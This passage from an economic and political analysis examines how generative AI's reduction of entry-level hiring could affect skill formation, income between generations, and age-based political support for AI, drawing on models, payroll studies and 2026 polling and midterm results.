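Employers could have trainees repay the cost by working for lower wages after their training, an option Rayo discusses. Recovering $195,000 over ten years would take $19,500 a year, which someone earning $150,000 could afford. But the contract would have to be enforceable if the employee wants to leave, and a person who owes her employer that much may be stuck in a bad job.

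Governments can share the cost. Singapore refunds up to 90% of wages while firms provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent, which gives no results for the scheme. In the first example, a 90% refund would cover $45,000 of the $65,000 yearly loss, so the firm would still not take on a junior unless she also did more valuable work. A subsidy for every junior post would also pay firms for many people they would have hired anyway. Ide suggests subsidising posts that give access to good mentors, like medical residencies, and possibly taxing or limiting tools that automate entry-level work. A tax would be hard to target because the same software can do a junior's task for a partner and also teach the junior how to do it.

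A training levy addresses poaching more directly, because firms that train nobody have to pay too. Britain's levy, introduced in 2017, takes 0.5% of large employers' pay bills and lets them spend the money on apprenticeships. In England, apprenticeship starts fell by about a quarter in the first full year, from 495,000 to 376,000. Employers put more of the money into higher-level courses, often for existing staff. A levy meant to protect beginners would therefore have to reserve money for new recruits.

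Redesigning junior work may be cheaper, and it has some experimental support. An employer could set its AI tools to give trainees hints before answers, as in the trial with school pupils, or have juniors attempt a task before comparing their result with the AI's. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that beginners will need time set aside for practice alone, like law students' mock trials, once their routine work is no longer worth paying for. The employer still has to pay for those hours, so redesign does more to help people who already have junior jobs than to create new ones.

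Garicano and Rayo both want universities to train students well enough that they add more than AI does from their first day at work. This would move the cost of early training from firms to students and taxpayers. The proposal also depends on students doing the difficult work themselves, and Yu and Moon's interviews suggest that many no longer do.

### When a shortage would show

When employers hire fewer beginners, the number of experienced workers falls only some years later. One technology executive quoted in Silicon Continent had stopped hiring programmers below a mid-level grade that usually requires three to seven years' experience. People who started work in 2023 reached three years' experience in 2026, so the group with three to seven years' experience should be the first experienced group to shrink. The table assumes that every yearly intake from 2023 onwards is a fifth smaller than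 before, and that people leave the occupation at the usual rate.

| Year | Shortfall among staff with 3–7 years' experience | Shortfall among staff with 10–19 years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 4% | None |
| 2028 | 12% | None |
| 2030 | 20% | None |
| 2033 | 20% | 2% |
| 2042 | 20% | 20% |

Employers in software and similar work would probably begin to notice a shortage of experienced workers around 2028. In professions where people take ten years or more to become senior, a shortage would not appear until the mid-2030s. If junior hiring did not begin to fall until 2024, as comparisons within firms suggest, both dates would be a year later.

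Having fewer experienced workers does not create a shortage if employers also need fewer. Pay would be the best sign of one. If firms were short of people with five years' experience, pay for that group should rise faster than pay for both beginners and 20-year veterans. Vacancies for them should also take longer to fill, and firms should start accepting applicants with less experience. So far white-collar wage growth has weakened, the opposite of what a general shortage would produce. By 2030 AI may be able to do much of what a mid-level employee does today, so employers might not need the people they didn't train.

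A decline in experienced workers' skills would be harder to detect, because AI can hide it until they work without the tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the procedures they did without AI, down from 28.4%. The study only compared results before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. These doctors had learned to find growths before they had AI, whereas trainees who use it from the start may never acquire the skill, a risk that medical educators call never-skilling.

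## What uneven losses mean for political support for AI

Voters partly determine how fast companies can deploy AI, because they can elect politicians who will restrict it, tax it or leave it alone. So far, young people have missed out on jobs in occupations exposed to AI, while most experienced workers have kept theirs. That could lead to either of two opposite political outcomes.

Support for AI might hold because the young workers losing out are less likely to vote. In the 2022 US midterm elections, fewer than 30% of citizens aged 18–24 voted, compared with about two thirds of those aged 65 and over. Young workers' losses are also easy to miss. Someone who is laid off knows when the job ended and which employer to blame, but a graduate whose applications all fail seldom learns whether the cause was AI, interest rates or a better candidate. Older voters also own most of the shares and pension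 savings that rise in value if AI increases profits.

Political support for AI might instead fail, because the losses also affect older people. Parents worry about their children's careers, and they vote more often than their children do. Unemployed graduates also have time and education, which help people organise. If companies wait until the next recession to replace workers with automation, as Goldman Sachs finds they have done before, people in their forties and fifties will lose jobs too, and they vote regularly and know what they have lost.

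In a hypothetical group of 1,000 eligible voters, 200 are under 30. If 33% of the young and 60% of the rest vote, the young cast 66 of 546 votes, or 12%. If 60 of the 200 can't find the work they trained for, those 60 cast about 20 votes, or 4% of the total. If each of them has two parents who vote at the older rate and feel just as strongly, the young workers and their parents together cast 92 votes, or 17%. The two forecasts therefore differ mainly over whether people vote on their own losses or on their family's.

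### How automation could move income from young to old

The first forecast assumes that older people gain from automation while the young lose. Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, show how this could happen in an economy where everyone lives for two periods. The young have no skills or property. They work for a wage, spend half of it, and invest the other half in machines and in their own training. When they are old, they live on what their skills and machines earn. The economy produces

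output = 10 × (L + u × M)^0.6 × S^0.4

L is the number of young workers, set at 1, M is the number of machines, u is how productive each machine is, and S is the skill of older workers. The formula adds young workers and machines together because they do the same work, so a better machine directly replaces a young worker. Older workers' skills complement that work, so they become more valuable as machines do more of it. (The paper gives both exponents as 0.5, but its published results match 0.6 and 0.4.)

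In Sachs and Kotlikoff's model, employers pay a young worker what one more would add to output, which is 0.6 × output / (L + u × M), where L is young labor, M is the stock of machines and u is their productivity. At the start, L and u are 1, M is 1.13 and output is 18.1, so the wage is 0.6 × 18.1 / 2.13 = 5.1. When every machine suddenly becomes ten times as productive, output rises to 51.9, but the wage falls to 0.6 × 51.9 / 12.3 = 2.5 and the old receive the rest of the output.

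| Income | Before | Just after machines improve | Long run | Just after machines improve, with a levy on the old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Older owners | 13.0 | 49.3 | 20.6 | 43.0 |

The damage lasts because the young save half of what they earn. When their wages halve, they buy fewer machines and less training, so the next generation starts work in an economy with less of both. Output eventually settles at 22.7, which is 25% higher than before, but wages are 60% lower.

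Sachs and Kotlikoff conclude that every generation loses except the one that was old when the machines improved. But later generations receive 20.6 instead of 13.0 in old age, and they consume more in total over a lifetime than people did before. Their wellbeing still falls by about 20% because the paper measures it as the square root of the product of consumption when young and consumption when old, which gives heavy weight to hardship in youth. A young voter who expected to own shares one day might see this trade-off differently from one who is struggling to pay rent.

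Better machines lower young people's wages in this model only if

ε_ML > ε_SN / θ

ε_ML measures how easily machines replace young workers, ε_SN measures how easily the combined output of machines and young workers replaces skilled work, and θ is skilled workers' share of income. If θ is 0.4 and ε_SN is 1, as in the example, ε_ML has to exceed 2.5. Sachs and Kotlikoff assume machines are perfect substitutes for young workers, which guarantees the result. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015), a follow-up, uses a different model, in which young workers and future generations are more likely to lose when people save little. In some versions of that model, small advances make later generations worse off, while large ones make them better off.

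The original model fits some of what has happened with generative AI, since it treats young workers as replaceable and experienced workers as complements, as the payroll studies suggest. But it has no unemployment, so all of the loss comes through wages, whereas US payroll records show fewer young people being hired with little change in starting pay. It also assumes that skilled older workers always gain, which leaves out 55-year-olds whose skills lose their value in a layoff, a group that may lose more per person than any other.

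### Which older people own the gains

Older Americans are much richer than younger ones. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances, the median net worth was $39,000 for households headed by someone under 35 and $409,900 for those headed by someone aged 65–74. The mean for the older group was about $1.8 million, more than four times the median, so a minority of rich households hold most of that wealth. A typical retired couple also has much of its money in a house, which doesn't gain value when AI companies' profits rise.

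The gains could still reach young people through their families. *The Best of Times, the Worst of Times*, which describes the same theory, notes that the old gain more than the young lose, so parents could compensate their children through gifts or inheritance and still come out ahead. In the example above, the old gain 36.3 and the young lose 2.6.

Families differ in how much of a child's loss they could make up from gains on shares. Suppose AI raises share prices by 15%, and a daughter who graduates into a weak market loses $27,500 over ten years, as in the earlier comparison of a graduate and a 50-year-old. Parents with $500,000 in shares gain $75,000, more than enough to cover her loss. Parents with $150,000 gain $22,500, which leaves the family $5,000 worse off, and parents with no shares have no gain to offset it. If the money comes as an inheritance, it may also arrive when the daughter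 is 60, long after she needed it. Share ownership therefore gives some older voters a reason to support AI, but it probably divides older people by wealth as much as it divides the old from the young.

### What each age group expects for jobs

People can expect AI to destroy jobs without fearing for their own, dislike AI for reasons unrelated to work, or want more regulation of a technology they like. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,397 American adults that asked separately about job losses overall, respondents' own jobs, their opinions of AI, and regulation.

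| Share who say this | Gen Z (born 1997–2008) | Millennials (1981–96) | Gen X (1965–80) | Baby boomers (1946–64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 81% | 71% | 67% | 66% |
| Concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete (workers only) | 26% | 34% | 25% | 35% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily life | 55% | 52% | 57% | 58% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 78% | 75% | 76% | 74% |

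Only the first row shows a clear difference between young people and older groups. The second row covers just 800 workers divided among four generations, so differences of up to about 9 points could be due to chance. Because it covers only workers, it also leaves out people who never got a job, the group most likely to have been hurt by a hiring freeze. Only 21% of Gen Z workers used AI in their job, compared with 39% of Gen X, which suggests that many of the young respondents had jobs with little exposure to AI.

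The Federal Reserve's household survey differs from Quinnipiac's on older workers. Moneywise's *Workers over 60 are the least worried AI will take their jobs* reports that in 2025, 23% of workers aged 18–29 and 24% of those aged 30–44 were concerned about losing their job to AI, compared with only 14% of those aged 60 and over. The Fed's survey is much larger than Quinnipiac's and asks about losing a job, which workers close to retirement may not expect even if software could eventually make their job obsolete. If the Fed's figures are right, the oldest workers mostly feel their own jobs are safe, though their unemployment has risen slightly in exposed occupations since ChatGPT's release.

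Expectations about jobs in general are now similar across most ages. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center. In it, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, as did 74% of those aged 30–49, 72% of those aged 50–64 and 63% of those 65 and over. The share among under-30s had risen 12 points from 61% two years earlier, the largest increase of any age group.

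Employment of Americans in their forties has held up well in occupations exposed to AI, yet they are as pessimistic about jobs as people in their twenties. This is some evidence that worry spreads beyond the people who have lost out. Those in their forties may be thinking of their children, or of their own prospects ten years from now. The survey can't distinguish between the two, and respondents have nothing at stake when they make a 20-year forecast.

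Young people worry about what AI will do to their own finances as well as to the labour market in general. In the fall 2026 Harvard Youth Poll of 2,024 Americans aged 18–29, 64% said that AI replacing jobs was a serious threat to their long-term financial security, and 68% said the same of the power of large corporations, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Democratic Youth Vote Dominates Midterm Predictions, Harvard Poll Finds* (2026). A year earlier, Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) found that 59% saw AI as a threat to their job prospects and 31% saw immigration as one, as reported in The Daily Beast's *Ominous poll warns Gen Z is rapidly losing faith in America*. Politicians who blame immigrants for young people's difficulties may therefore find a smaller audience than those who blame AI.

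### Whether people notice jobs they were never offered

Many graduates who were not hired think they know why, although the first forecast implies they should be unsure. In a 2026 survey by the job site ZipRecruiter, 47% of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field, according to NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). One graduate NPR interviewed had applied for about 450 jobs since the previous September and had 19 interviews but no offers. She thought AI might be part of the reason, because it could do entry-level work efficiently.

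Graduates who blame AI for their rejections could be wrong about the cause. NPR also describes a study by Ramp, a financial software firm, and Revelio Labs, which compared AI spending and headcount at more than 21,000 US firms. At the companies that invested most in AI, entry-level headcount grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. This doesn't show that AI created those jobs, because fast-growing companies may both spend more on AI and hire more graduates. Still, it shows that applicants can infer little about the cause from a rejection alone. Graduates who blame AI will vote on that belief even if interest rates or remote work made it harder for them to find a job.

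Layoffs, by contrast, are still rare but widely known about. In a poll of 1,075 people aged 18–34 reported in *Youth poll* (Talev, 2026), 3% said they had lost a job to AI, eight times as many (24%) knew someone who had, and 61% knew nobody. Word of mouth could make a small number of layoffs matter politically, although the respondents can't tell any better than economists whether AI was the reason.

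Worry may also depend on how employers behave. Gallup surveyed American workers in four waves between 2023 and early 2026. In most waves, only 3% or 4% thought their job was very likely to disappear within five years because of new technology. Workers who use AI were more anxious about being displaced, except where management practices were well structured. If using AI causes this anxiety, older workers, who use it less, could become more anxious as they start using it. But it may not be the cause, because people who already feel at risk may take up AI sooner.

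### Views of AI and of regulation

Young Americans used to be the most relaxed about AI, and they no longer are. McClain and Park report the share of each age group that is more concerned than excited about AI's growing use in daily life:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
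| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Concern about AI has risen by 16 points in two years among people under 30 and fallen by 12 points since 2023 among those aged 50–64. This would be expected if young people were losing out and people in late mid-career felt secure. That explanation fits people over 65 less well, because they are the most concerned even though they have the most wealth and the fewest jobs to lose.

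Gallup asked a different question and found the same change among young people. In its 2026 survey with Bentley University, 47% of adults aged 18–29 said AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. The 11-point increase in the last year was the largest in any age group.

Lost jobs probably explain only part of this. Pew's younger respondents also largely expect AI to make creativity and human connection harder, and they are as likely to say that chatbots hurt their own creativity as that they help it. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026) reports that most people under 30 use chatbots, yet they are the most sceptical about AI's future, so unfamiliarity does not explain their views. This gives AI companies little reason to expect opposition to fade as people get used to the tools. However, people who disapprove of AI but keep using it may not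 vote to restrict it.

The age gap almost disappears on regulation. In the Quinnipiac survey, between 74% and 78% of each age group born after 1945 thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. The gap between the parties was much wider, at 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) also shows a party divide, with 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans saying the government has done too little. Even among people with a very positive view of AI, 43% agreed, so wanting more regulation is a poor measure of opposition to AI.

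Voters may also want regulation for reasons other than jobs. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2026) reports that 56% of voters think AI hurts job creation in the United States and 21% think it helps. On privacy, 63% think it hurts and 13% think it helps. A law that protected personal data might satisfy many people who want more regulation without helping graduates who can't find work.

People who want the government to act on AI don't necessarily trust it to do so. In a Pew survey reported in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 67% of adults distrusted the government to regulate AI, 59% distrusted companies, and nearly two thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy.

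### Whether job risk changes how people vote

A single poll can show that worried people want different policies, but not that the worry changed their minds. The political scientist Baobao Zhang tested whether it does in three survey experiments, reported in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), by telling some American workers, chosen at random, about the effects of automation on jobs. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it did not change what they wanted on welfare, immigration or trade. This suggests that even a large rise in the share of people who expect AI to destroy jobs might have little effect on policy.

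But reading about a threat has a much weaker effect than experiencing one. *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, when factories were installing robots. Voters who were more exposed to robots were more likely to support radical-right parties, even after accounting for views on immigration and other common explanations.

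The study is especially relevant to young people because its measure of exposure to robots includes people who were never hired as well as people who were laid off. A voter's current occupation is a misleading guide to exposure, because someone whom robots kept out of a factory may now work in a shop. The researchers therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before the robots arrived, then combined this with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the country was adopting robots. The study casts doubt on the idea that never being offered a job has no political consequences, although it doesn't separate people who were never hired from those who were laid off.

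How far this carries over to generative AI is uncertain. Robots mostly replaced manual workers, many of them in towns that depended on a single industry. Generative AI affects office work, and the young people shut out of that work are often left-leaning graduates in large cities. If they turn against the political system, they may choose different parties than displaced factory workers did. The voters in the European study also had more than a decade to react, while US junior hiring in exposed occupations has been falling behind for less than four years.

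### The 2026 midterm elections

The US elections of 3 November 2026 were the country's first national vote since AI agents became able to do long office tasks. Democrats regained control of Congress, and economic issues hurt President Trump's party, according to CBS News (2026). There is little sign that jobs lost to AI were among those issues.

In May, 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts chose AI as the most important issue facing Congress, according to Navigator Research's *Navigating the Battlefield Toplines* (2026). Voters in an AP-NORC survey before the midterms put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, as EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported. In an Associated Press survey of about 80,000 voters on election day, about four in ten named the economy as the top issue and about three in ten named the state of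 democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

Poll questions about voters' top issues can understate AI's role, because a voter who can't find work would probably choose "the economy". *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. Those voters could include many parents of unemployed graduates, but most were probably thinking of prices, since Pew linked the result to growing concern about the cost of necessities.

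The change in young people's votes is similarly hard to attribute to AI. Young voters were less likely to support Republicans for the House than they had been to support Trump in 2024, according to a second PBS News report on the same survey. In the Harvard poll a month earlier, Democrats led by 63% to 26% among people aged 18–29 who said they would definitely vote. But 63% of them described their vote as opposition to Trump and his policies. Among registered young people with at least an even chance of voting, 91% said the cost of living was important to their vote and 88% said government corruption was.

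*Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that in September voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats on AI. One would expect the opposite if fear of AI had pushed young voters towards the Democrats, but the Republican lead covers voters of all ages, so it could hide a Democratic lead among the young.

The Harvard poll gives some support to the forecast that the young will stay politically weak. Only 9% of the young people polled thought the country was going in the right direction, yet just 33% said they would definitely vote, down from 40% before both the 2018 and 2022 midterms. People who think neither party will help them may stay at home instead of voting against whoever is in power. The decline was uneven, though, with 50% of young Democrats and 34% of young Republicans certain to vote, so a party that depends on young people's votes has reason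 to take up the issue.

### Opposition to data centres

AI did matter in the midterms through data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. They were a major factor for over half of voters, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and large majorities opposed having one built in their community. Most of these opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed local data centres and still voted for their party.

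Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* put opposition to data centres at 63% in July 2026, up from 42% in December 2025. It rose from 52% to 79% among people with postgraduate degrees and from 28% to 37% among those with only a high-school diploma. Graduates do the work most exposed to AI, so some of them may oppose data centres because they fear for their own or their children's jobs.

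The reasons people give for opposing data centers suggest that their opposition doesn't come from fear about work. Critics in PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* complain about noise, falling property values, and energy and water use. When Quinnipiac offered opponents three reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water and 41% noise. Job losses were not on the list, so opponents couldn't choose them. Among supporters, 77% chose job creation. Graduates are also more likely to be Democrats, which could explain the difference by education even if fear about work played no part.

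Even so, the campaigns against data centres could slow AI more than anger about jobs has. Residents of every age can oppose a specific data centre at its planning hearing, whereas the loss of junior jobs is spread across thousands of employers that never announced it. The older homeowners whom the first forecast counts as AI's natural supporters have a reason to object when a developer wants to build a data centre nearby, even if they own shares in the companies that will use it.

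### Sharing the gains or slowing down

Supporters of rapid deployment can argue that halting a useful technology is a poor way to help the people it hurts. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, young workers have an income of 5.1 if the economy keeps its existing machines. If it adopts the new ones, the government can take about a fifth of the machines from older people, own them permanently and pay the young most of the income the machines produce. The young then have 8.6, and older people still have more than three times their original income. Slower deployment would also delay any benefits AI brings to medicine, prices and the tax revenue that funds pensions.

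Opponents can use the same numbers. Without the levy, the young get 2.5, so they benefit from the new machines only if the redistribution happens. The redistribution would cost the old 6.3, and the old cast more votes. Young people who doubt that older voters would agree to it have good reason to prefer a delay, at least until the compensation is law. Pew's figures show widespread distrust of both government and companies, which suggests that many people would doubt a promise of compensation. Governments could reduce that doubt by passing the compensation first, which need not delay deployment for long.

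No country has tried a levy like the one in the model, which takes property from all old people. A tax on the very rich would avoid a conflict between retired people and their grandchildren. In the Harvard poll, 54% of young Americans, including 42% of young Republicans, supported an annual tax of 2% on household wealth above $50 million. A typical household aged 65–74, with about $410,000 in wealth, would pay nothing. The question did not mention AI, so the poll doesn't show whether such a tax would make young people more willing to accept AI.

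How a government spent the money would also affect support. Suppose a tax on AI profits raises $50 billion a year. An equal payment to each of about 260 million American adults would be about $190, which many would hardly notice. Paying only the 30 million or so people aged 18–24 would give them about $1,700 each, but most of them don't vote in midterms and most have not lost a job to AI. The second payment would do more for the people affected but would probably win fewer votes.

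Subsidies for junior posts have a similar problem. Graduates in subsidised jobs may never learn that the subsidy got them hired, just as rejected applicants may never learn that AI was the reason they weren't. Employers know what they receive, so they may become the policy's most reliable defenders. Parents might notice if youth unemployment fell, but a government would struggle to prove that the subsidies caused it.

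Wage insurance for people over 50 is likely to be more popular, relative to its cost, than retraining accounts open to all ages. Its payments are easy to recognize and go to people who tend to vote, and a 55-year-old who never makes a claim still knows that a layoff would cost them less. Retraining accounts would reach more people, but their value depends on finding a job afterwards, and someone who trains and stays unemployed may end up angrier than before.

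These are guesses based on who would benefit and who votes, because surveys of worry don't measure how people would react to help. If they are right, governments have an incentive to protect older workers first. Mid-career and older voters might then continue to tolerate rapid deployment while entry-level jobs disappeared, which would keep support for AI high for some years. During that time, the young people who went without that protection would get older and start to vote more.
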